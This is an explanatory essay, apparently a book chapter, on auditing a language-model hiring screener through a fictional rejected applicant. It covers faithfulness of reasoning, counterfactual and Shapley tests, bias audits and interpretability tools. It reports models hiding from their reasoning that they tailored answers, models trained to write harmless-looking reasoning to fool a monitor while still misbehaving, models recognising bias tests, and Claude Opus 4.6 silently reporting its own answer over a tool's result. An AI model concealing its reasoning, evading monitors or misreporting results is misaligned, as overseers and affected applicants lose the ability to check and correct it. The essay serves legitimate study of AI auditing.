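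Across the four combinations, between 43 and 58 per cent of answers followed the user's leaning. All 15 models were less likely to state in their reasoning that they had decided to tailor the answer when the cue came through a tool rather than the user's message, and also when they had to infer it. They stated this less often with the tool than with the user's message by 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, one of the few fully open models in the group.

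This result is discouraging for anyone auditing a hiring system. In the lawsuit imagined earlier, Karim's lawyers found an email in which the operations manager asked for "someone who knows the local market". If the company's software had retrieved that email along with Karim's application, the model would have had to infer the manager's preference from raw correspondence supplied by a tool. Every model's reasoning disclosed the least under that combination of conditions.

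Instructions did not reliably help. Gema and colleagues told the models to cite the source of every relevant piece of information and say how it had shaped their answer. The gap between the two channels narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of those seven, it narrowed mostly because the models got worse at disclosing cues in the user's message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning made little difference.

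The researchers also asked GPT-5.6-Luna, a recent OpenAI model, to judge which answers were tailored to the user. Given one tailored and one untailored answer, it would rank them correctly 71 to 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Showing it the reasoning as well as the answer improved this by only one or two percentage points when the cue was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the cue came through a tool. A weaker monitor improved slightly more when shown the reasoning.

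Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. Any short account of a huge computation has to leave things out. For some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. Giving models more computation when they answered raised the share of chains that mentioned the hint to as much as 90 per cent in some settings. A hint could also change the answer by changing the reasoning without being mentioned in it, in which case the written steps would still have led to the answer.

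The objection is a good one, so an auditor shouldn't dismiss the assessment of Karim as invention. Her employment gap may well have counted against her. But Karim's complaint is about what the assessment leaves out. If her foreign degree led the model to emphasize the gap, every sentence of the assessment could be accurate and it could still omit the fact that would win her case. The hint tests show that an auditor can't treat the omission of the degree as evidence that it played no part.

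### What open weights add

A hosted service may show users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text, and the summary may omit the sentence an auditor needs. The final answer is a poor substitute for the reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young examined 10,506 cases in which open-weight models followed misleading hints. Words connected with the hint appeared in the reasoning but not the answer in 55.4 per cent of cases, and in neither in another 11.8 per cent. These words show only that the model mentioned something related to the hint, but an auditor who couldn't see the reasoning would miss those mentions.

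Researchers can run a hint test without the weights. For *Lie to Me*, Young ran all 12 models through a commercial service that returned their reasoning. But a host could shorten or withhold that text, while an auditor with the weights can always generate it in full. With Karim's application and the company's instruction, an auditor could produce a thousand assessments and count how many mention the gap, how many mention the degree, and how often each kind ends in rejection. These would all be new assessments, and the text that preceded her actual rejection survives only if the company saved it.

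The auditor could also edit the reasoning, for example by deleting the sentence about recent experience, and let the model continue. If a rejection is still just as likely, that sentence probably contributed little. A changed verdict is harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues warn, edited reasoning may look unlike anything the model would write itself, and the model may be reacting to the oddity. An auditor can't remove one thought from a human recruiter's deliberation and let the rest proceed, so people can't be tested this way.

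### Are people and models equally opaque?

According to the universal inscrutability argument, the law should demand no more explanation from a model than from an official, because nobody understands in mechanistic detail how either a brain or a language model reaches a decision. Zerilli and colleagues reach much the same conclusion. In *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, Slosser and Olsen (2025) defend the argument against Sarid and Ben-Zvi, who point out that courts want the reasons that moved an official, which they can ask for, and have no interest in the official's brain chemistry. Slosser and Olsen reply that motives are also hidden, and may have little to do with what justifies the decision in law. They think the law should judge how good the stated reasons are, whether a person or a machine produced them.

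This works best where the law requires only that a decision have adequate grounds, as it might for a building permit. It works badly for Karim, because the question in discrimination law is whether her origin affected the outcome, and a language model can write equally respectable cases for rejecting her and for advancing her. The procedure in *McDonnell Douglas* exists because an employer can give a lawful reason that isn't the real one.

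Barez and colleagues accept that people also rationalise, but they give three reasons for holding models to a stricter standard. Investigators can check a person's account against documents, whereas people often take a model's reasoning at face value. Training can also teach a model to keep its real objectives out of its reasoning. The third reason is that researchers may inspect a model's activations at will, which nobody may do with a person's thoughts. The first reason is about current habits, and an auditor could check a model's account against documents too. The third is the strongest, but outsiders can inspect the activations only if they have the weights.

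Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, rejects the claim that people and machines are equally opaque. He argues that when people give a reason, they also commit themselves to it. A recruiter who rejects someone for lack of recent experience can expect criticism for later advancing a similar applicant, and so has a motive to keep applying the stated standard. This makes the reason a better guide to later decisions, even though it may not have accurately explained the first.

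Some of his evidence comes from the choice-blindness experiments, in which people defended choosing faces they had not chosen. When shown the same faces later, participants tended to choose the one they had defended. In a similar experiment on political opinions, false feedback about people's own answers changed their views for at least a week, especially if they had given reasons.

Peters contrasts this with software that explains another program's decisions. Suppose a program predicts reoffending from ethnicity, but the explaining software attributes its predictions to age, which correlates with ethnicity in the records. The explanation stays wrong until a programmer corrects it, because the explaining software cannot affect the program. A person who cited age would tend to start using it. Peters claims only that people are sometimes more transparent for this reason. He grants that they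 may not act on their stated reasons, and that experts can absorb prejudices during their training.

The argument is about future conduct, so it offers little to someone challenging a single past decision. Karim wants to know why the recruiter rejected her, and the recruiter's later consistency can't make a false explanation of that decision true. If the recruiter began applying the recent-experience standard strictly to everyone after rejecting her, an investigator who compared later decisions might even conclude that the standard had been the real reason for her rejection.

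People rarely accuse one another of inconsistency, and Peters infers from this that their stated reasons are fairly reliable. But only someone who can compare decisions can make that accusation, and rejected applicants don't see each other's files. In Karim's case, only a lawsuit revealed the recruiter's leniency towards two other applicants. A standard as vague as "recent experience" also leaves room for bias, because it is easy to apply strictly to some people and generously to others. Peters's argument is more convincing for judges who publish their reasons and doctors whose colleagues review their work.

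Language models also differ from the software he had in mind because the same model writes both the reasons and the verdict. The reasons can influence the verdict that follows, but rejecting Karim doesn't change the model's weights, so they don't affect the next application unless the company supplies the earlier assessment. This helps an auditor, who can test in June the same model that decided in January, whereas a recruiter who has spent those months living up to a stated reason will have changed.

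Peters also says that an explanation is useful if it lets people predict later decisions. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* with three small open-weight models that answered questions about short passages. A stronger model tried to predict their answers to a second question about the same passage. Reading the step-by-step reasoning behind the first answer raised the stronger model's accuracy by 18 to 24 percentage points. Reading an explanation written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4.5 points.

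However, much of the gain remained when one model's reasoning was used to predict other models' answers. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and predictions of the other models' answers by 18. The reasoning apparently helped mostly by providing information about the passage. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson claimed that a person's explanation often tells us little more than an outsider could have worked out.

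A company could try to give its model the kind of commitment that Peters describes. It could add earlier decisions and reasons to the model's instructions, or write a rule that a foreign degree must never count against anyone. It could then test the model on thousands of applications to see whether it complied, which would be a much stricter check than colleagues' occasional complaints about a recruiter. But the results from Gema and colleagues suggest that a model may not follow instructions about its reasons.

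Training has had mixed results. Barez and colleagues describe an attempt to penalise inconsistent explanations that only partly succeeded; on complex problems, the models often went back to giving plausible but untrue reasons. In another study, DeepSeek-R1, which its developer had trained to reason at length, mentioned hints 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for the more conventional DeepSeek-V3. But when researchers rewarded models for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor, the models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still misbehaving. Similarly, if a company rewarded its screener for never mentioning foreign degrees, the screener might leave them out of its assessments while its verdicts still depended on them.

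### When a judge cannot give the real reason

Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, challenges the assumption that good human decision makers can supply the explanations that machines can't. People who demand an explanation usually want what she calls an aligned one, in which the reasons that justify a decision are also the reasons that produced it. Cox argues that even a conscientious judge who knows her own mind may be unable to give one because of normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do, including what is morally right, even when the facts are clear.

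Her example is a fictional case before a judge named Hugh Mann. A self-driving car is heading for a crowded junction. Turner, a security researcher, hacks it and makes it swerve, which saves the crowd but injures Primo, a cyclist, who sues her. Under one legal theory, Turner must pay because she used Primo's body as a means of saving others. Under the other, public necessity is a complete defence. Mann thinks the two theories are equally likely to be right. Under either theory, the correct ruling is obvious and the opposite ruling would be a serious wrong.

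| Possible ruling | If Turner must pay | If necessity is a complete defence |
|---|---|---|
| For Primo, because Turner used him as a means | Right | Obviously wrong |
| For Turner, because necessity is a complete defence | Obviously wrong | Right |
| For Turner, adding that the case was hard and a coin settled it | Obviously wrong | Obviously wrong |

Cox says it is rational for Mann to toss a coin between the first two rulings, because each has an even chance of being right. But Mann can't rationally announce the toss, because under both theories a coin should not decide this case, and the third ruling is wrong whichever theory is correct. He should therefore publish the ordinary legal argument for whichever side the coin favoured. His opinion may be a good justification for the ruling, but it won't describe how he decided.

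An even split is rare, but Cox argues that the same thing happens when a judge leans towards one theory or uses a more sophisticated method than tossing a coin. The conclusion depends on both theories condemning disclosure. A theory that valued candour highly enough might prefer the honest opinion, but Cox replies that in some cases no such theory will be available. Her argument is strongest for judges, because their published reasons are part of the ruling and guide later courts. A recruiter torn over Karim could write "close call" in the file without making the decision any worse.

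The model's decision resembles Mann's in that its assessment cited recent experience but left out the random draw that produced the verdict, in which "advance" had a 38 per cent chance. Unlike Mann, the software draws at random even when the case isn't close. The model is also easier to investigate. Anyone with the weights, the full text up to the verdict and the settings can calculate the 38 per cent, while Mann's coin leaves no record unless he confesses. Cox concludes that the demand for aligned explanations gives no reason to prefer a human judge, though she doesn't claim that machines explain themselves well. She allows that the absence of such explanations may make a judge's character more important.

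### Who answers for the model

The freight company can penalise a recruiter who lied, but not a model. It could delete or retrain its copy of the model, which might protect later applicants. But if the weights are open, other companies may still be running the same faulty model, and the developer can't recall their copies.

Somebody therefore has to answer in the model's place. Slosser and Olsen say that in administrative law the institution has to justify a decision, and an official who explains it speaks for the institution. The same approach would make the freight company responsible for explaining Karim's rejection, whether a recruiter or a model made the decision. Cox describes a related argument by the legal scholar Aziz Huq that machine decisions contain judgments people made while building the system. On that view, the developer may also bear some responsibility.

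Suppose an auditor inspected the weights and proved that the foreign degree had caused the rejection. The company might say that the developer had trained this prejudice into the model. The developer might reply that it had released a general-purpose model with a warning against using it to screen applicants, and that the company had never tested it. Both could be telling the truth, and the weights would be the same whichever of them was at fault. To decide between them, a court would need the licence, the company's instructions, any tests it ran and the law on what employers must check.

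The company is also best placed to make the commitment that Peters describes. If it tells applicants that it will reject people for employment gaps longer than a year but never for where they studied, a regulator can test the model against that promise and penalise the company for breaking it.

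## Re-running a decision with the input changed

An auditor who distrusts the model's assessment of Nadia Karim can test the decision without relying on that assessment. A counterfactual test runs the decision again with one thing changed, to see whether the outcome changes. This is the clearest advantage a model has over a person, because the model keeps nothing from earlier runs, so the versions of Karim's application it has already processed don't affect the next result.

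### Testing the name

The auditor makes two copies of the application that differ in a single feature, and keeps the model version, the company's instruction, the temperature and all other settings the same for both. The software draws words at random, so one run of each copy would prove little. The auditor therefore runs the model many times on each copy and compares how often each leads to "advance".

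Suppose one copy keeps Karim's name and the other replaces it with Emma Collins. In 200 runs of each, the model advances Collins 118 times (59 per cent) and Karim 92 times (46 per cent). The 38 per cent chance calculated earlier applied only after the model had written one particular assessment, whereas each of these runs produces a new one. The difference is 13 percentage points, and the usual formula gives its 95 per cent interval:

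0.13 ± 1.96 × √(0.59 × 0.41 / 200 + 0.46 × 0.54 / 200) ≈ 0.13 ± 0.10

The true difference is therefore probably between about 3 and 23 points. This range is wide, but more runs would easily narrow it. If the rates stayed the same over 20,000 runs of each copy, the range would shrink to between 12 and 14 points.

The copies differ only in the name, and chance is unlikely to have produced the gap, so the name affected the model's verdicts. A single pair of names is still weak evidence about ethnic origin, because the names also differ in how common they are and in the social class they may suggest. Auditors usually test many names of each kind.

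Karim's own question is whether she would have advanced under another name, and these figures don't answer it. The model also rejected Collins in 82 of the 200 runs, so Karim might have lost anyway. As with the callback rates of human employers, the figures only set limits. By the same formula, another name would have reversed at least this share of Karim's rejections:

(0.59 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) ≈ 24 per cent

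The upper limit is 100 per cent, because the same rates would result if another name had reversed all her rejections and turned most of her successes into rejections. That seems far-fetched, but no number of extra runs can rule it out, because each run produces a verdict under only one name.

To do better, the auditor would have to repeat the original run with a different name but the same luck. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, describe software that can do this. For each position in the text, it adds a separate random number uₜ to the logarithm of every token's probability pₜ and picks the token with the highest total:

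chosen token = the t with the largest value of log pₜ + uₜ

If the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, the software picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigned to it. The software also saves the state of its random-number generator, so it can reuse the same numbers after someone edits the text. In one demonstration, a Llama model wrote a story about a Captain Lyra, and the researchers changed her name to Maeve. With fresh random numbers, the new story diverged from the original after a few words. When the software reused the original numbers, the opening stayed the same, but the ending changed from sad to happy.

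For a one-word verdict, this method gives the bottom of the range, 24 per cent. It keeps the original word unless another has become relatively more likely, so every run that advanced Karim would also have advanced Collins. But other ways of turning random numbers into words produce the same probabilities and different answers about individual runs. The result therefore applies to Karim's own rejection only if the company's software used this method and saved the numbers. If nobody saved them, the technique in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) can infer numbers that would have produced the observed text, though they may not be the ones the software used.

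At a temperature of zero, the model's output has almost no random variation between runs, apart from small numerical differences between computers, so one run under each name shows whether the name changed the decision.

### Dividing the credit between features

Changing one feature at a time can mislead when features work together. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) makes this point about the shortcut of measuring one input's effect with all the others set to neutral values. A common alternative is the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a team's winnings among its players. Here it is used for attribution, which means assigning each part of the input a share of responsibility for the output.

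Take another applicant to the freight company, who has a local degree and a reference from a former employer. The auditor runs the application with both, with each alone and with neither. The model advances the applicant with probability 0.20 with neither, 0.50 with only the degree, 0.30 with only the reference and 0.80 with both. The degree adds 0.30 when it comes first and 0.50 when the reference is already there, and the Shapley value is the average:

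degree: ½ × [(0.50 − 0.20) + (0.80 − 0.30)] = 0.40

reference: ½ × [(0.30 − 0.20) + (0.80 − 0.50)] = 0.20

Together the credits account for the whole rise from 0.20 to 0.80. With n features, the credit for feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is any set of features that excludes feature i, and v(S) is the probability of advancing when the application contains only the features in S. The formula averages how much adding feature i changes this probability over every possible order of adding the features.

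The credits are tidy, but they hide how the features combined. In this example, the degree and the reference together add 0.20 more than the sum of what each adds alone, and the method splits that bonus equally between them. A model with no such bonus can produce identical credits:

| | Neither | Degree only | Reference only | Both | Credit for degree | Credit for reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
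| Features reinforce each other | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Features act separately | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

An applicant with a degree and no reference would do better with the second model, but the credits don't show this. A rejected applicant who wants to know what to change therefore needs the four probabilities.

An auditor who removes a feature also has to decide what to put in its place. An application without a degree might state that the applicant never went to university, or it might have no education section at all, and the model could react to the second version just because it looks odd. Karim's employment gap follows from the dates of two jobs, so closing it means lengthening a job or inventing one, and these changes could affect the decision differently.

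The number of runs also grows quickly with the number of features. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) calculated exact values for five components of a prompt, which required testing all 32 combinations. Twenty features would require more than a million versions of the application, or about 210 million runs at 200 per version. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which defends the method for financial text, acknowledges that exact calculation becomes intractable and suggests grouping features. *llmSHAP* (2025) adapts the method to models whose answers vary from run to run, and notes that feature attributions are necessarily approximations.

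With a limited set of features, researchers can test every combination and report how the features interact. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) did this for Malt, a European freelancer marketplace. They built 10,800 profiles of software developers from every combination of features such as skills, experience, daily rate, reputation and name. They paired each profile with 16 project descriptions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rate all 172,800 pairs three times.

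Insufficient experience and a lack of earlier projects on the platform lowered freelancers' scores the most. Names suggesting a woman or an Arab man made little difference on average, but the weight given to skills and experience varied with the name. A simple weighted sum of the features accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores, so a list of each feature's contribution would have been a fair summary overall. It would have missed the interactions with gender and ethnicity, on which a discrimination claim may depend. The design also removed the correlations found among real freelancers, such as that between experience and price, so the weights describe the model's behaviour on a population that doesn't exist.

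### What the 2026 hiring audits found

Economists send matched applications to human employers, and researchers have sent the same kind to models in far larger numbers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs. Each advertisement came with four pairs of applicants who differed only in name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. The models judged one applicant at a time, answering yes or no at a temperature of zero.

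The oldest model, GPT-3.5 from 2023, accepted applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names, which is close to the gap that Kline, Rose and Walters found among large American employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while ten of the other twelve models tested on gender favoured women, by as much as 5.8 points.

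The counts behind these averages are more useful to an individual. GPT-3.5 gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs, favouring the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443. Because the temperature was zero, the researchers could list each decision that a change of name reversed. Bertrand and Mullainathan could not do that for the human employers in their study. The small Llama model with the 3.01-point gap gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15 per cent, so many decisions can depend on a name even when the average gap is modest. Some of these reversals may have had nothing to do with race, since swapping one White name for another might also have changed some answers. An auditor would need to run that comparison as well.

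Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, asked ten open-weight models to choose between pairs of job applicants in 76 occupations. They ran each version of each comparison 20 times and reversed the order of the applicants in half the runs. The models tended to favour Black, female and younger applicants. The finished models chose older applicants between 1.2 and 12.7 points less often than younger ones.

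The researchers also tested the base version of each model, which had only the first stage of training. In eight of the ten models, the later stages made the outcome worse for older applicants. They also made the models agree more. The share of applicants rejected by at least nine of the ten models rose from 5.6 per cent for the base versions to 17.3 per cent for the finished ones. Human employers differ widely in whom they disfavour, so an applicant rejected by one company may do well at the next. If employers adopt similar models, Karim could get much the same judgment everywhere.

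*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on résumés in the standard Japanese format. Résumés with women's names scored 0.162 points higher on a ten-point scale than those with men's names. Telling the models to ignore gender made no meaningful difference, but removing the name eliminated almost all of the gap.

Removing Karim's name might help her less, because her application would still mention a university abroad. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) removed names from résumés and kept the stated languages identical, so that only passages about interests and community activities suggested an applicant's background. Open-weight models still identified the intended ethnic or cultural group about three-quarters of the time. With the faintest clues, the rate ranged from 9 to 69 per cent, depending on the model.

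Other audits differ on the direction of bias, or on whether there is any. In Kitahara and Yamaguchi's *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six small models gave women lower scores when job advertisements used words such as "competitive" and "decisive". They gave non-White applicants lower scores when advertisements used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". The researchers stated each applicant's gender or race instead of suggesting it with a name, and in the gender test the job titles changed along with the wording.

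Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and the open-weight Kimi K3. Applicants with Black names received slightly higher ratings in hiring, but none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups, including this one, remained significant after correction for the number of tests. For lending and triage, the ranking tests were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of the size reported in earlier research on charitable aid.

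These results are less contradictory than they look, because the audits used different models and asked them different questions. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) describes an earlier experiment, on older models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, which shows that the direction of the bias can depend on the question. Given the same résumé, the models were more likely to hire a woman than a man, but most of them recommended paying her less.

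Together, the audits give little support to the assumption that current models simply reproduce employers' traditional preference for White men. But they give Karim's lawyers no reason to drop the case, because most compare Black and White or male and female applicants, and none tests a foreign degree at a freight company. Even if the average gap were zero, the effect on her application could still be large.

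### When the audit produces the bias

Part of the disagreement comes from how the audits are designed. Chen and Xiao also asked nine models to compare résumés that differed only in the added passages. When they forbade ties, the models overwhelmingly picked whichever résumé came first, and one comparison with Anglo-Australian applicants gave a selection-rate ratio of 0.39. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models called at least 94 per cent of the pairs equal, and the disparity disappeared.

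They conclude that the forced choice created the disparity. But a company with one interview slot also forces a choice. If the freight company's software made the model pick between two applicants, a forced-choice test would be the right one, and an applicant rejected because her résumé was shown second would have a legitimate complaint.

Vohra and Ravikiran measured the effect of position directly. When models ranked four applicants of varying quality, being listed first gave an applicant an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. The data were too noisy to establish that position mattered more, but they suggest that it mattered at least as much.

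Rewording the instructions had no detectable effect in the same study, although at first it seemed to. Under one paraphrase, applicants with Black names scored 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. The researchers came close to reporting this as bias before they noticed that their own schedule had assigned the Black names to weaker applications. When they compared applications of similar strength, the difference fell to 0.01 points.

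In other studies, the results depended heavily on wording. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with a simple hiring test in which several leading models showed almost no bias. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. The models then favoured Black and female applicants by up to 12 percentage points, even though every prompt told them not to discriminate. That is four times the largest racial gap that Gao and colleagues found. The models' reasoning showed no sign of the bias. *DeFrame* (2026) found that switching between positive and negative framings of a question could reverse which group a model favoured.

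Some of this variation would occur even if the wording stayed the same. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) asked eight models whether they agreed with stereotypes about various groups. When they put the same question in three equivalent ways, 10.5 per cent of the answers changed, compared with 6.3 per cent when they repeated identical wording three times. With 200 responses per model, using a single prompt gave a bias score that differed by 10.6 points on average from the score for the full set of prompts. Spreading the 200 responses at random over hundreds of prompts reduced the error to 1.9 points.

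An auditor assessing a model in general should therefore vary the prompts widely. To investigate Karim's rejection, however, the auditor should use the freight company's exact instruction and lay out the application as the company's software did, because a result from a cleaner or more neutral prompt would be about a decision the company never made.

Models may also behave differently when a request looks like a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models their own earlier requests in a new session and asked what the purpose had been. The models volunteered that it was a fairness or bias test 89 per cent of the time for sets of identical applications under different names, but only 2 per cent of the time for sets that mixed stronger and weaker applications. They had ranked every identical set as a tie. Identical applications deserve equal ranks and the instructions allowed ties, so this does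 not prove that the models were concealing a preference. Still, an audit that looks like ordinary work is more likely to show how a model treats ordinary applicants. Submitting one copy of Karim's application at a time makes the test look more ordinary, because the model never sees the copies side by side.

### What downloaded weights add

These tests need only query access, and several of the audits used hosted models. Having the weights makes the tests more dependable and more precise.

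A company that hosts a model can limit what an auditor asks or detect the audit. When Hoffstedde and colleagues replaced applicants' names with a placeholder, GPT-4o's safety filter refused 42 per cent of the requests. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that a provider could recognise monitoring queries and give consistent answers only to those. With a downloaded copy, the auditor can run as many tests as the hardware allows without anyone else learning what they were. Bone and colleagues ran the mid-sized models in *Monocultural Biases* on a single high-end chip in about 24 hours. The largest open-weight models need many such chips, which an applicant's lawyer is unlikely to have.

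With the weights, an auditor can also compute exact output probabilities. If the freight company's model answered with a single word, the auditor could get 0.59 and 0.46 without running each copy 200 times. Because the model writes an assessment first, the auditor still has to sample assessments, but can record the exact probability of "advance" at the end of each one. This gives a narrower interval than counting verdicts from the same number of runs. It also reveals changes that a count would miss, such as a name that lowered the probability from 0.45 to 0.38 but left the verdict at "reject" because the company had set the temperature to zero.

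Hosts often withhold token probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 working connections to hosted models through OpenRouter, which gives access to many providers. Only 23 per cent returned probabilities, and those covered between 5 and 20 tokens. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message stating that the company's reasoning models do not support log probabilities.

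The other benefit is having a version that stays the same. A hosted model may change between a rejection in January and a complaint in June, and the auditor would then be testing a different decision maker. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and detected 37 probable changes. None of the providers they asked would give details. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models that companies were hosting for others, so a downloaded copy may not match what a provider was running. The freight company ran the model on its own servers, so its copy can serve as the unchanged version if nobody has updated or replaced it since Karim's rejection.

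## Reading a model's internal states

Suppose the auditor's tests show that the fourteen-month gap counted against Nadia Karim. The tests don't show whether the model treated the gap as a sign of rusty skills or of having had a child. Rejecting her for the second reason would be sex discrimination in many countries. An auditor with the weights can look for the difference in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing her application.

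A model's internal states consist of a great many unlabeled numbers. Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open-weight model, computes a list of 3,584 numbers for each token at each of its 28 layers, or about 100 million numbers for an application of 1,000 tokens. Researchers usually call each list an activation. They have developed several tools for interpreting activations, but output that is easier to read tends to be harder to check.

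### Probes, features and oracles

A linear probe, the simplest of these tools, estimates the answer to one yes-or-no question. It multiplies each number in the activation by a coefficient, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + … + cₙhₙ)))

Here h₁ to hₙ are the numbers in the activation, and the constant b and the coefficients c₁ to cₙ come from labelled examples. For Karim's case, the auditor could write a thousand applications that explain a gap by the birth of a child and a thousand that explain it by an injury. The auditor would run the model on each one, record the activation just before the verdict, and fit the coefficients that best separate the two groups. Karim's application gives no reason for her gap. If the probe gave her application a high score, the model would be representing her gap much as it represents gaps that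 follow a birth.

That would be a useful lead, but the probe might have detected something that merely accompanies births in the examples, such as a mention of family. The model might also represent the idea of a birth without using it to reach the verdict. Probing would also miss any concept that researchers didn't think to look for.

Probes can also stop working when a model is trained further. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) kept training models after fitting probes to them, and within 1,500 training steps the probes did little better than chance. The information was still in the activations, but in a different form, and a simple conversion made the probes work again. A probe fitted to the public version of a model may therefore fail if the freight company has trained its own copy further, so the auditor would need the company's weights.

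With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the auditor doesn't have to choose a question in advance. An SAE approximates an activation as a sum of a few learned patterns, called features:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed list of numbers as long as the activation, and each f is the strength of that feature in this activation. Training rewards the SAE for rebuilding activations accurately and penalises it for using many features at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero. The idea is that a model represents far more concepts than an activation has numbers, so each number plays a part in many concepts and is hard to interpret by itself.

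Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that nothing in this training makes the features readable. A person or another model has to name each feature afterwards, by reading the passages where it is most active and looking for what they share. A label can fit those passages and still be wrong, because it may describe something that only tends to occur alongside what the feature tracks. If Karim's application activated a feature labelled "career breaks", the auditor would have to check whether the feature also responds to any two dates far apart.

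An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about a model's activations in plain English. Researchers train it on cases where they know the answer. For instance, they tell a model to mention quantum mechanics in its next reply, record its activations, and train the oracle to answer questions about that reply from those activations. An auditor could ask an oracle how the model interpreted Karim's gap.

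The question put to an oracle may suggest an answer. For *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained several oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question changed their scores by up to 10 per cent in either direction. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers used a minimal training method, so other oracles may be more reliable, but leading questions are as risky with oracles as with human witnesses.

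### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a team at Anthropic, presented it in May 2026. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, takes an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one, training minimises the average squared distance between them:

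loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers report the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their reconstructions missed between a fifth and two-fifths of the variation, which could include whatever an auditor is looking for.

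The loss does not require the text to be true, or even to be English. Unmodified copies of the model produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on another Claude model's summaries of the passage leading up to each activation. The verbaliser then wrote several descriptions of each activation, and training favoured those from which the reconstructor recovered the activation most accurately. A penalty kept the writing near its original style. In early runs without the summaries, some NLAs drifted into garbled text even as their scores rose. The finished NLAs showed little sign of a hidden code. Paraphrasing their descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words apparently carried the information.

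Making an NLA requires a copy of the model, so only the developer can make one for a closed model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, announced ready-made NLAs for several open models and the code for training others. Training one takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open-weight model from Google, the main phase took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, and the largest open-weight models are more than ten times that size. Each description also runs to hundreds of tokens, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, though Karim's application is shorter than that.

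### The rigged calculator

While testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic's researchers noticed that it sometimes ignored the results of its software tools. In one test, they asked it to run code to solve a simple arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately.

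According to the NLA descriptions, the model had worked out 491 while reading the problem and later used that stored answer instead of the tool's. The descriptions also referred to deception and an incorrect answer, but only at the token where the model gave its result. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

They then checked this account with an attribution graph, a diagram of how internal features influenced each other and the output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the problem. A feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's result, but it influenced the final answer less. Since the graph relies on SAE features rather than the verbaliser's text, its agreement with the account is good evidence that 491 came from the model's own arithmetic. It doesn't confirm the subtler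 claim that the model had no plan to deceive, because that claim depends on where certain words appeared in the NLA's descriptions.

The auditor would like an equally specific account of Karim's rejection. But arithmetic is an easier case, because the intermediate result is a definite number and the researchers knew what it should be. Nobody knows in advance what an activation would look like if the model had treated an employment gap as a sign of rusty skills.

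### Descriptions that are partly false

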